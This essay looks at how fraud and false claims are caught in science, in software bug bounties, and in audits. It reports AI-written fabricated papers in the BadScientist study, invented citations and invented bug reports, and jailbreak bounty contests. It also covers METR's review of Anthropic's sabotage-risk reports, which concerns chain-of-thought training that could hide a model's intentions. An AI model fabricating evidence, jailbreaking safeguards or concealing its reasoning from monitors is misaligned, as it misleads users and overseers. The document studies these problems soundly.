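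The sample leaves out papers that reviewers kept from publication, so it can't show the reviewers' overall success rate. It also contains little proven fraud, since the retraction records list falsified or fabricated data for only three of the 160 papers. Duplicated articles, errors and plagiarism were much more common. A reviewer who complained about unreliable results would also count as having detected the problem, even without suspecting that anyone had made them up.

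### Outsiders who look for fraud

Much of the detection happens after publication, when people choose to look. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, examined the images in 20,621 biomedical papers by eye. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) reported that 3.8% contained inappropriately duplicated images. In at least half of those papers, features such as rotation or alteration of the copies suggested deliberate manipulation. Bik needed only the published figures, which the original reviewers had also seen.

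Other volunteers and researchers check text and numbers. Jennifer Byrne's team used software to screen more than 11,700 genetics papers and found 712 that described at least one wrongly identified genetic sequence, according to ILCN, a lung cancer news outlet. A paper may report switching off one gene with a sequence that actually matches another. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised a test that needs only arithmetic. If 20 people each answer with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. In 2017 they applied the test to 71 psychology papers and found at least one impossible average in about half of them. Many of these will have been honest errors.

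Suspect papers can sometimes be identified without being read. *Paper mills* are businesses that sell authorship of ready-made papers. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Pirelli (2026) compared more than 4,000 titles and topics advertised on social media with conference proceedings published by IEEE, an engineering society, and matched 2,062 papers to sale offers. Matched papers made up 23.51% of one conference's proceedings.

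These methods catch people who reuse an image, copy the wrong sequence or report mathematically impossible averages. A fabricator with a good image generator can make a new picture for each experiment, leaving no duplicate to find. Checkers can find much more with the raw data. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to it over about three years. Where he had individual patients' records, he judged that 67 of 153 trials (44%) contained false data. Where he had only the manuscript, the figure was 6 of 373 (2%). The journal did not request records at random, so some of the gap reflects which trials its editors already distrusted. But Carlisle often found the evidence in the spreadsheets, such as blocks of rows copied from one patient to another.

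In 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,000 Covid-19 patients based on records that the company Surgisphere said it had gathered from hospitals on six continents. Outside researchers soon noticed oddities, including more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. Three of the four authors commissioned an independent audit, and when Surgisphere refused to hand over the full records, they retracted the paper within two weeks of publication. The journal's reviewers could hardly have verified the data, since even most of the authors had not seen the hospital records. *The Lancet* later required more than one author to have accessed and verified the data.

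Colleagues and students often have better access to a researcher's work than any reader. In 2011 three young researchers at Tilburg University reported the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had been giving his students and co-authors data from studies he never ran. Investigators found fraud in 55 of his papers, all of which had passed peer review. But insiders who report fraud may be accusing the person who decides whether they get a degree or a job.

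### What happens to accusers

Outsiders who allege fraud also take risks. Data Colada is a blog by three behavioural scientists, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons. In 2023 they alleged that someone had tampered with the data in four papers co-written by Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor. Part of their evidence came from a spreadsheet whose hidden calculation records suggested that someone had moved rows between experimental conditions. Gino denied falsifying data and sued Harvard and the bloggers for at least $25 million, partly for defamation.

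A federal judge dismissed the claims against the bloggers in September 2024, treating their conclusions as protected opinion because they had shown readers the evidence. Gino's contract claims against Harvard continued. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 and later filed a counterclaim accusing her of using falsified data in her own defence. The bloggers had needed lawyers for a year, and supporters donated more than $300,000 towards the cost. A sleuth without their reputation might reasonably have stayed quiet. Many sleuths reduce the risk of being sued by posting anonymously on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers, but anonymity also means they have less to lose if they are wrong.

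Sholto David, a biologist in Wales, did much better financially. In January 2024 he wrote a blog post about duplicated images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. He also sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people bring claims on behalf of the US government when someone has obtained federal money by deceit. In December 2025 Dana-Farber agreed to pay $15 million to settle the case, which concerned research grants, and David's share was about $2.6 million. The law generally gives a whistleblower 15–25% of the recovery if the government takes over the case and 25–30% if it does not. Joseph Thomas, a former analyst at Duke University, received $33.75 million in 2019, when Duke paid $112.5 million over fabricated data from a lung research laboratory.

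These rewards would pay for a great deal of checking, but their size depends on how much federal money was involved, not on how much harm the false paper did. Someone who exposes a faked study that had no American grant gets nothing. The law also requires whistleblowers to file in secret while the government investigates, and restricts claims based on facts already made public. Someone hoping for a reward therefore has a reason to delay warning other scientists, although David had published his concerns. To deter false accusations, a court can order the whistleblower to pay the defendant's legal fees, but only if the claim was clearly frivolous or meant to harass. Journals have also begun to consider paying people directly for finding errors, as software companies do.

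### Invented references reach the conferences

Reviewers of AI research now face the same kind of fake citations as judges. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. The rate rose sharply once authors began using language models widely. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the fake references.

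In December 2025 GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, reported more than 50 hallucinations in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that several human reviewers had missed them. The following month GPTZero reported more than 100 invented citations in about 50 papers already accepted by NeurIPS, another leading conference, or roughly 1% of the papers it scanned. The NeurIPS organisers replied that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate the research. That is true, but it does show that the authors had not read everything they cited.

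References are unusually easy to check automatically, because a program can look up each one in a few databases. GPTZero, which has an obvious interest in finding plenty of problems, has worked with ICLR's organisers on screening submissions. The *Science* journals began screening images with a program called Proofig in 2024, and Marszalek says *Scientific Reports* uses a range of automated tools.

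Some authors have left even plainer signs in their manuscripts, such as instructions to replace the reported results before submission. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who studies peer review, searched for papers with such instructions. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 30 examples of these instructions or unfilled blanks, 20 from submissions to ICLR 2027 and the rest from the preprint server arXiv. One submission repeatedly includes the warning that "all values are simulated placeholder results". Shah cautions that these statements do not establish whether anyone ran the experiments, used AI or meant to deceive. A text search can find such papers before a reviewer spends two hours on them, but it would miss the same papers if their authors had deleted these statements.

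### AI reviewers and fabricated papers

Pangram Labs, another detection company, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 in full. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI reviewers can catch papers with no research behind them. They had GPT-5 invent a topic, results and graphs, then write them up as a complete machine-learning paper. The model used one or more of five tactics: exaggerating its improvements, comparing itself only with weak alternatives, adding impressive-looking statistics, polishing the presentation, or hiding a gap in a mathematical proof.

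Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then scored each paper. The team set two acceptance thresholds by having the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. With the stricter threshold, which came closest to matching the conference's 32% acceptance rate, the panel accepted 32–67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the tactic. With the slightly lower threshold, it accepted 49–82%. The panel accepted papers with exaggerated improvements most often.

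Depending on the tactic, at least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern about 31–52% of the papers. But the concerns did not consistently affect the scores. o3 still gave acceptable scores to 26–52% of the papers it flagged, and o4-mini to 50–100%.

Jiang and colleagues next told the models to look for fabrication in each review, using 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ICLR submissions. The share of papers flagged by at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The instruction asked the models to look for fabrication without tying their findings to the acceptance decision. Jiang and colleagues recommend that no flagged paper be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would fix the problem, but false accusations would do more harm.

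There would be many of those. The table shows how accurately the models classified the papers, either during a review or as their only task. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model and task | Fabricated papers caught | Real papers wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, during a review | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3, detection only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini, during a review | 0% | 8% | 46% |
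| o4-mini, detection only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, during a review | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Half of the test papers were fabricated, so even the best result looks better than it would in practice. If 20 of every 1,000 submissions were fabricated, o3 at its best rates would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag about 440 honest papers.

The reviewers were models from the first half of 2025 that saw only the manuscript and couldn't search the literature, run code or ask for data. Stronger models with those tools should catch more, at least when a paper's claims conflict with something outside it, just as GPT-5 caught far more false legal citations once it could search. But better models have not made AI reviewing dependable. Voss reports a University of Auckland study from October 2026 in which GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent model tested, gave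 identical scores across ten repeated reviews for only 56.5% of papers. The study measured consistency, not fraud detection, but a fabricator who can resubmit would benefit from inconsistent scores.

### Would it pay to screen every paper?

Journals rely on trust partly because the alternative is expensive. The *BMJ* reserved the right to ask for raw data and used it once or twice, and Smith reports that the editors found reviewing the data "difficult, expensive, and time consuming". He put the average cost of reviewing a paper at about £100 at the time, and thought journals would not move far beyond trust unless the rest of science did too. If nearly all authors are honest, most of the money spent on fully auditing every paper would go to confirming honest work.

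The strength of this defence depends on how common fraud is. In 2009, Daniele Fanelli combined earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. In a large Dutch survey published in 2022 and designed to protect respondents' anonymity, about 4% admitted to fabricating data in the previous three years, and a similar share admitted to falsifying it. These figures are shares of scientists, not papers, and some fabricators presumably don't confess even anonymously. Bik's figures suggest that roughly 2% of biomedical papers contain manipulated images, but they leave out every other kind of fraud. Only around 0.2% of papers are retracted, but that counts only the cases that somebody caught and a journal acted on.

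Suppose 2% of papers contain fabricated data, and a $1,000 audit detects the fabrication in half of those papers. A journal that audited every paper would then spend $100,000 for each fabrication it found. That might be worthwhile for a drug trial that could change how doctors treat patients, but not for a paper that few people will read. The money for the research has already been spent by the time a paper is submitted, so an audit can prevent only the losses of people who would rely on the paper. On these figures, there is a convincing case for trusting ordinary papers rather than auditing them in full.

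The argument that looking for fraud costs too much is much weaker for clinical trials. If 40% of the trials in a group contain false data, as among those whose records Carlisle examined, the same audit costs $5,000 per fabrication found. The argument also fails for quick checks. After the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology* began screening images in accepted papers, its staff needed about half an hour to resolve a problem found before publication and about six hours to resolve one found afterwards. Looking up references takes even less time.

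A journal can discourage fraud by committing in advance to audit only a share of papers. If exposure would hurt an author nine times as much as a successful fabrication would help, auditing slightly more than 10% of papers would be enough to deter fabrication, provided the audits catch every case. If they catch only half, the journal would have to audit slightly more than 20%. But authors would have to keep their raw data and hand it over on request, and the journal would have to find someone willing to spend days reading it.

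## Bug bounties and the cost of false reports

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer of money to anyone who reports a security flaw in a product. Software companies have paid strangers to find flaws this way since the 1990s. The finder resembles an opponent in a lawsuit, because they profit by showing that the product is less safe than the company thought. But there is usually no independent judge, so the company that made the product decides whether the finder is right and how much the discovery is worth.

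### From report to payment

One unusually well-documented programme belonged to curl, free software that transfers data over the internet and has more than 20 billion installations. Suppose a researcher in 2024 finds that curl reads past the end of a block of memory when a server sends a malformed cookie. She first has to confirm that the flaw is in *scope*, meaning that the owner has offered to pay for flaws of that kind. The curl project paid for flaws in its products but not in its website, though people kept reporting "information exposure" on the website, where everything was already public. She then reports the flaw privately through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties, so that criminals can't exploit it before curl's developers fix it.

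Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and belongs to its security team, describes what happens next in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The team then consisted of seven experienced maintainers. One of them replies to the researcher, on average within an hour. Several then read the code and run the researcher's *reproducer*, a small program or input that triggers the flaw on demand. They can reject the report, treat it as an ordinary bug or accept it as a vulnerability. If they accept it, they work out its severity with the researcher, who typically rates it higher than they do, and they sometimes overrule her. They write a fix and publish the flaw in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

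The researcher would have earned about $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and nearly $5,000 for a high one. A separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid these rewards and gave curl a share for each flaw, so the curl team, unlike a company that pays rewards from its own budget, had no financial reason to reject a good report.

The researcher can earn a reward but has no duty to search the whole program, so she can stop after reading only the cookie code, and nobody has to tell curl's maintainers which parts remain unexamined. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that AI scanners from Anthropic and OpenAI could find nothing more in curl. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that his company's scanner found six vulnerabilities within days. AISLE sells such scanning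 and was plainly advertising, but the earlier scanners' empty results had not shown that curl was free of flaws.

### When finders invent flaws

A bug report is also evidence, and the bug finder can fabricate it. In the talk slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) analyzes one AI-written example. The function named as the cause did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session and memory contents were made up. The finder was now producing the evidence that needed checking, and curl's maintainers had to check it.

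For the first five and a half years, bad reports were tolerable. Stenberg counted 477 reports up to late 2024. About 15% described real vulnerabilities and 19% ordinary bugs, and most of the rest were quick to dismiss. In 2025 the share of real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By July about a fifth of submissions were obvious "AI slop", and Stenberg suspected that AI had misled the people who submitted many of the others.

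Disproving a polished but false report takes time. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, so each one took the team 1.5 to 12 hours of work. If one report in 20 is real, the team would spend more than 28 hours on the other 19, even at the lower figure. Some maintainers may have had only three hours a week for curl.

A finder risks much less. The average reward up to late 2024 was $1,220, so someone who can produce a report in ten minutes with a chatbot, and has a 1% chance of being right, can expect to earn about $12. Stenberg thought many of the people who sent such reports believed they were helping.

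curl tried several deterrents. According to LWN, a news site about free software, it added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could return under new names, and public shaming helped only somewhat. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* announced that payments would stop on January 31, 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg suspected that the money explained much of the flood. It can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties.

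### After the payments stopped

The invented reports largely disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reports that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that the share of real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%. Nearly every report now involved AI. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Ending the bounty may have deterred some opportunists, but better AI tools probably account for most of the improvement, since the number of reports would have fallen if ending the bounty were the main cause.

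In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring. The problem was now the number of true reports. curl published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release that month. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the main maintainers as overloaded and announces that people should report low- and medium-severity flaws in public from October 26. Volunteers can then help assess and fix them, though attackers also see them sooner. On December 5, Stenberg's weekly email listed 19 vulnerabilities awaiting publication. The team had just postponed work on another 25 AI findings until after the next release.

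Those 25 came from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important free software. Its first batch for curl, in November, contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and classed three as not bugs. The remaining report was backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

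Most of these reports resembled misrepresentation more than fabrication, because the bugs were real but were not the security problems the scanner reported. The project had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% success rate is not directly comparable with rates from earlier years. Even so, 41 of the 45 findings identified something worth fixing, and 11 of those bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote.

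### The arithmetic of false accusations

A fairly accurate checker can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose it examines 1,000 items, of which 2% are flawed, and that it catches 90% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound items. It reports 18 of the 20 flawed items and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of its 67 reports, or 27%, are right. If p is the share of items that are flawed, k the chance that the checker catches a flaw, and f the chance that it flags a sound item, then

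share of reports that are right = pk/(pk + (1 − p)f)

I change one thing at a time in the table. In the last row, the owner requires a reproducer, and I assume that 80% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones can meet this requirement.

| Situation | True reports | False reports | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| The checker catches every flaw | 20 | 49 | 29% |
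| The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |
| Only 0.2% of items are flawed | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |
| The owner requires a reproducer | 14.4 | 4.9 | 75% |

Catching more flaws barely improves the chance that an accusation is true. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the best AI checkers of policy research went from catching about 30% of planted errors to 99% in 18 months. That is a large advance, but the false-alarm rate matters more to an author judging how likely an accusation is to be true, and the same will apply to AI critics in debate.

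Fixing flaws also makes later reports less reliable, because p falls and equally careful finders are wrong more often. Stenberg wondered whether something like this had happened at curl, where researchers might already have reported the easy flaws by 2025. But the record number of vulnerabilities in 2026 suggests that plenty remained and that most people reporting in 2025 could not find them.

### Proof, deposits and reputation

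A reproducer shifts work from the owner to the finder. If curl had refused to read any report without one, the first attempt to run it would have exposed the invented crash in Stenberg's slides. But a reproducer proves only that the software behaves in a certain way. The OSS-Scanner findings came with reproducers, and the maintainers still had to decide whether each behaviour could hurt anyone. AI models often demonstrate a problem with a sequence of options that no real program would use.

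The requirement excludes people who can see a mistake in the code but can't build a demonstration. It also excludes flaws that appear only under rare timing or on unusual hardware. Fewer people are excluded than before. Stenberg says writing a reproducer was once a difficult part of the job and now takes "just a prompt or two".

A deposit changes the finder's incentives instead. Suppose a flaw earns $500, writing the report takes almost no effort, and the finder forfeits a $50 deposit if the owner rejects it. Reporting then pays only if the finder has at least a 9% chance of being right (50/550). That would discourage the chatbot user with a 1% chance, but not the checker in the table, whose reports are right 27% of the time. To discourage that checker, the deposit would have to exceed about $184.

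Sums of that size would also deter many honest people, especially those in poorer countries and those who report flaws without wanting a reward. A finder also has to trust the owner not to reject a valid report and keep the deposit. Truebit can take deposits from challengers because a computation settles the dispute, whereas the severity of a software flaw is partly a matter of opinion. Stenberg rejected an entry fee because handling international payments and refunds would make work for the project, and because the fee would put off some people with real findings.

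Reputation scores cost honest finders no money. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a programme owner rejects a report as invalid. This matters to established researchers, but anyone willing to open a new account can avoid the penalty. A programme can also admit only people with good scores, and *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) notes that private bounties often do this.

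curl's payment records show what such a rule could cost. Up to late 2024 the project had rewarded 69 findings from 27 people. The five most successful accounted for 44 of the findings, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, for 25. A club of five would therefore have kept the majority of the discoveries and avoided nearly all the junk. But 27 of the 69, or 39%, were somebody's first rewarded finding in curl. If curl had accepted reports only from people it had already paid, nobody could ever have joined. Records from other programmes would help with this, though not for a user who stumbled on a single serious flaw.

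### Paying for errors in published research

Journals and universities could offer similar rewards for finding errors in papers. The University of Bern is funding a trial called ERROR (*Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research*), which began in February 2024. Its organisers choose influential papers, starting with psychology and other social sciences, and find a specialist to examine each one, including its data and code.

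The psychologist Malte Elson, one of the founders, described the payments in a *Nature* article quoted by Slashdot. A reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that rises with the seriousness of any errors. Authors receive 250 francs for preparing files and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones.

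Unlike a software bounty, ERROR assigns each paper to a reviewer and pays a basic fee even if they find nothing, so a clean result means that a specialist has at least looked. The bonus still gives the reviewer a reason to exaggerate. ERROR partly guards against this by having another researcher, called a recommender, weigh the review and the authors' response.

The trial aimed to check 100 papers in four years, according to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. At the basic rates alone, that would cost up to 125,000 francs. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reported that by mid-2024 ERROR had finished only one review and had 12 under way. For that first review, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined a literature review by Jan Wessel, checked a tenth of the papers it covered, and found only minor errors.

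A more serious finding followed in January 2025, when ERROR (2025) announced that a study by Eric Hehman and colleagues linking police killings to regional racial bias contained a major error that affected a core conclusion. ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction. Hehman publicised the result himself and thanked the reviewers. These results show that paid reviewers can find errors that journals missed, but there are far too few results to show how common such errors are. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues also want to estimate whether the benefits justify the cost, counting the later grants and research that a flawed paper might have misdirected.

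ERROR is poorly suited to catching fraud because it examines a paper only if the authors agree. Someone who invented a dataset is unlikely to give it to a specialist for the chance of 500 francs. The programme acknowledged in December 2025 that it could not compete with million-dollar rewards for whistleblowers, such as the one Sholto David received that month. ERROR should work better for honest mistakes, since authors who cooperate make checking easier and have little reason to fear a small correction.

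### Bounties for AI systems

AI developers also run ordinary security bounties. In March 2025 OpenAI raised its highest reward from $20,000 to $100,000. Its programme covers flaws in the company's software and excludes most complaints about what its models say, because these are rarely separate bugs an engineer can fix. In October 2025 Google opened a bounty for AI products that pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. It covers attacks that make an assistant act against its user, such as hidden instructions to unlock the user's door. It does not cover false statements or *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

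Other programmes pay for *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many forbidden questions. In May 2025 Anthropic invited researchers to attack its protections against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons misuse, and offered rewards of up to $25,000. That July, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. OpenAI chose who could take part and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. In these programmes the developer writes the test, judges the answers and pays the reward, and outsiders generally can't check the submissions it rejected.

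Anthropic has published more about its earlier contests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic put a newer version, which refused fewer harmless requests, on a public website with eight levels. After about 3,700 hours of attempts, four people had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Because the two systems differed, the second result doesn't prove that the first contest missed something, but it does show that a failed search on one version guarantees little about the next.

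Reproducing a reported problem is also harder with a model than with curl. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI's safety bounty, opened in March 2026, accepts an attack that hijacks a user's agent only if it works at least half the time. This rule excludes flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works 30% of the time, even though an attacker who tried it ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

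Developers can't verify some findings by repeating them. A developer can rerun a jailbreak and get the same instructions for making a pathogen, but it can't safely follow them to see whether they work. Sharma and colleagues instead judged answers by whether they were about as detailed as those of an unprotected model, which would give credit to a detailed answer that was wrong. A developer also can't easily reproduce a deception that occurred once in an agent's week-long task, after web pages and files have changed. It has to rely on logs, which usually only it has in full. A finder who has only a transcript can't prove that it is genuine, and a developer can expose a forged one only if it kept the original conversation.

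Someone can check an invented citation without making the model invent it again. Yet Google's bounty would pay nothing to a person who found the three nonexistent papers in the drug report, because Google treats false statements as ordinary product feedback.

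## Red-team and audit contracts and what a hired examiner must find

A hired examiner has to do what the contract says, while a bounty hunter can stop searching whenever the work stops paying. The contract may require far more than a volunteer would do, or far less than readers of the final report assume. AI developers hire *red teams* to attack a system and find its weaknesses, and bring in outside reviewers to check whether the developers' claims about it are true.

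### The terms that matter

Suppose the developer of the research agent that wrote the drug report hires a firm to test the claim that its agent never invents sources. If the contract covers only invented papers, the firm can honestly report a clean result even if many of the agent's citations misrepresent real papers. The firm also needs the search logs to notice papers that the agent found and left out, so the contract has to provide them.

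The firm's findings are also limited by how much time it has. If the agent invents one citation in 1,000 and the firm has time to look up 500, it has only a 39% chance of coming across at least one invented paper. If it finds none, the developer could advertise that outside experts found no invented citations.

A testing firm's incentives depend on who chooses it and who pays it. A developer that can hire somebody else next year has some power over a firm that wants to keep the work. Testing firms' contracts usually require them to carry out agreed tests with reasonable care, not to find every flaw, and often cap the damages they would owe if they miss something. If the developer can block publication, the public may see only the favourable reports.

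### What a financial auditor owes

Company audits are the oldest large-scale version of this arrangement. The main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud lies with the company's managers and board, according to the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), a summary of the international standard. The auditor must plan and perform the audit to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement due to fraud. A misstatement is material if it could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, so an auditor can follow the standard and still be deceived.

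The American standard for audits of listed companies, AS 2401, sets the same goal, but it also says that audits rarely involve authenticating documents and that auditors are not trained to do so. The older international standard let auditors accept records as genuine unless they had reason to doubt them. According to Ciferi, a company that makes audit templates, the revised version removes that principle for financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. IAASB (2025) says the revision also requires auditors to apply professional scepticism more consistently and to use a "fraud lens" when assessing risks.

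Stricter wording may not change much if auditors treat it as paperwork. Ciferi reports that the Dutch regulator examined 32 audits and found insufficient evidence on fraud risks in 23. The teams had the right checklists but had not adapted their procedures to the risks they identified.

The collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in 2020 shows how a token check can miss a large fraud. Wirecard claimed to hold €1.9 billion in accounts that did not exist. The *Financial Times* reported that its auditor, EY, had for several years accepted documents from Wirecard and an outside trustee instead of asking the bank that supposedly held much of the money. In 2020 two Philippine banks said that documents describing the accounts were fake, and EY refused to approve the latest figures. One direct enquiry to the right bank could probably have exposed the forgeries.

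Germany's audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients. Outsiders who lose money may have no claim of their own. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that auditors generally owe their duty to the company and its shareholders as a body, not to investors deciding whether to buy shares. An auditor's expected penalty for a miss can therefore be much smaller than the loss.

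### Who finds fraud first

Auditors are seldom the first to detect fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Tips first revealed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and external audits only 2–3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and competitors 2%. Competitors have a motive to expose a rival's fraud, but employees have better access to evidence such as invoices.

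This comparison is somewhat unfair to external auditors, because 90% of the cases involved people stealing or misusing their employer's assets, often in amounts too small to matter to the accounts as a whole. Only 6% involved false financial statements, which are the auditor's main concern. Those frauds typically went undetected for two years, twice as long as the typical case.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, 7%. Employees exposed 17%, although reporting fraud often damaged their careers. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim rewards under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

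Neither set of figures measures the share of frauds that auditors catch, because both leave out undiscovered frauds, false entries that a company corrected before publishing its accounts, and frauds deterred by the prospect of an audit. But the figures suggest that a developer's own staff are at least as promising a source of warnings as an annual outside audit.

### Changing who hires the auditor

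The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

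In practice, plants shopped for lenient auditors. Plants in the experiment's comparison group reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit. Carrying one out would usually have cost more than that, so some auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the rest under the old rules. The new arrangement had four parts:

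- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched these *back-checks*.

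The team also ordered back-checks at some plants in the comparison group, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of those plants were within the legal limit for particulates, an important air pollutant, but the back-checks showed that 59% were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

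Under the new scheme, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants in the scheme than at plants that still hired them directly, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

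About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than at the others. The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, so more accurate reports mattered partly because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because the researchers introduced the first three together and added the bonus for every auditor in the scheme a year later. Duflo and colleagues offer non-experimental evidence that the bonus improved accuracy further. They also explain why the parts probably depend on each other. An auditor on a high flat fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. Back-checks would have less effect if auditors could still attract customers with a reputation for leniency. And an auditor paid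 less than the measurements cost would have a reason to skip them.

Back-checks also made the existing penalties for false reports more credible. So the experiment does not show that a regulator could achieve an 80% improvement by copying only the central fund.

### What METR could see and say

AI developers mostly choose their own outside reviewers. The best-documented example is METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models and has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on its systems. Anthropic (2025) described the first of these reports as practice for obligations it might later face under its safety policy.

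METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own initiative that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and samples of test data. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny.

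One assumption concerned the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR had not inspected the training records itself, but its request for details prompted Anthropic, which had access to them, to investigate further. Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report.

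METR also tried to test whether Anthropic's answers were honest. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but by publication it had interviewed only one, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR agreed that the risk was low, but it relied partly on evidence it could not directly verify, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into the newer model.

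The terms changed over the following year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considers whether the same model could automate research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed models that Anthropic had by mid-July.

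| Review | What Anthropic supplied | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
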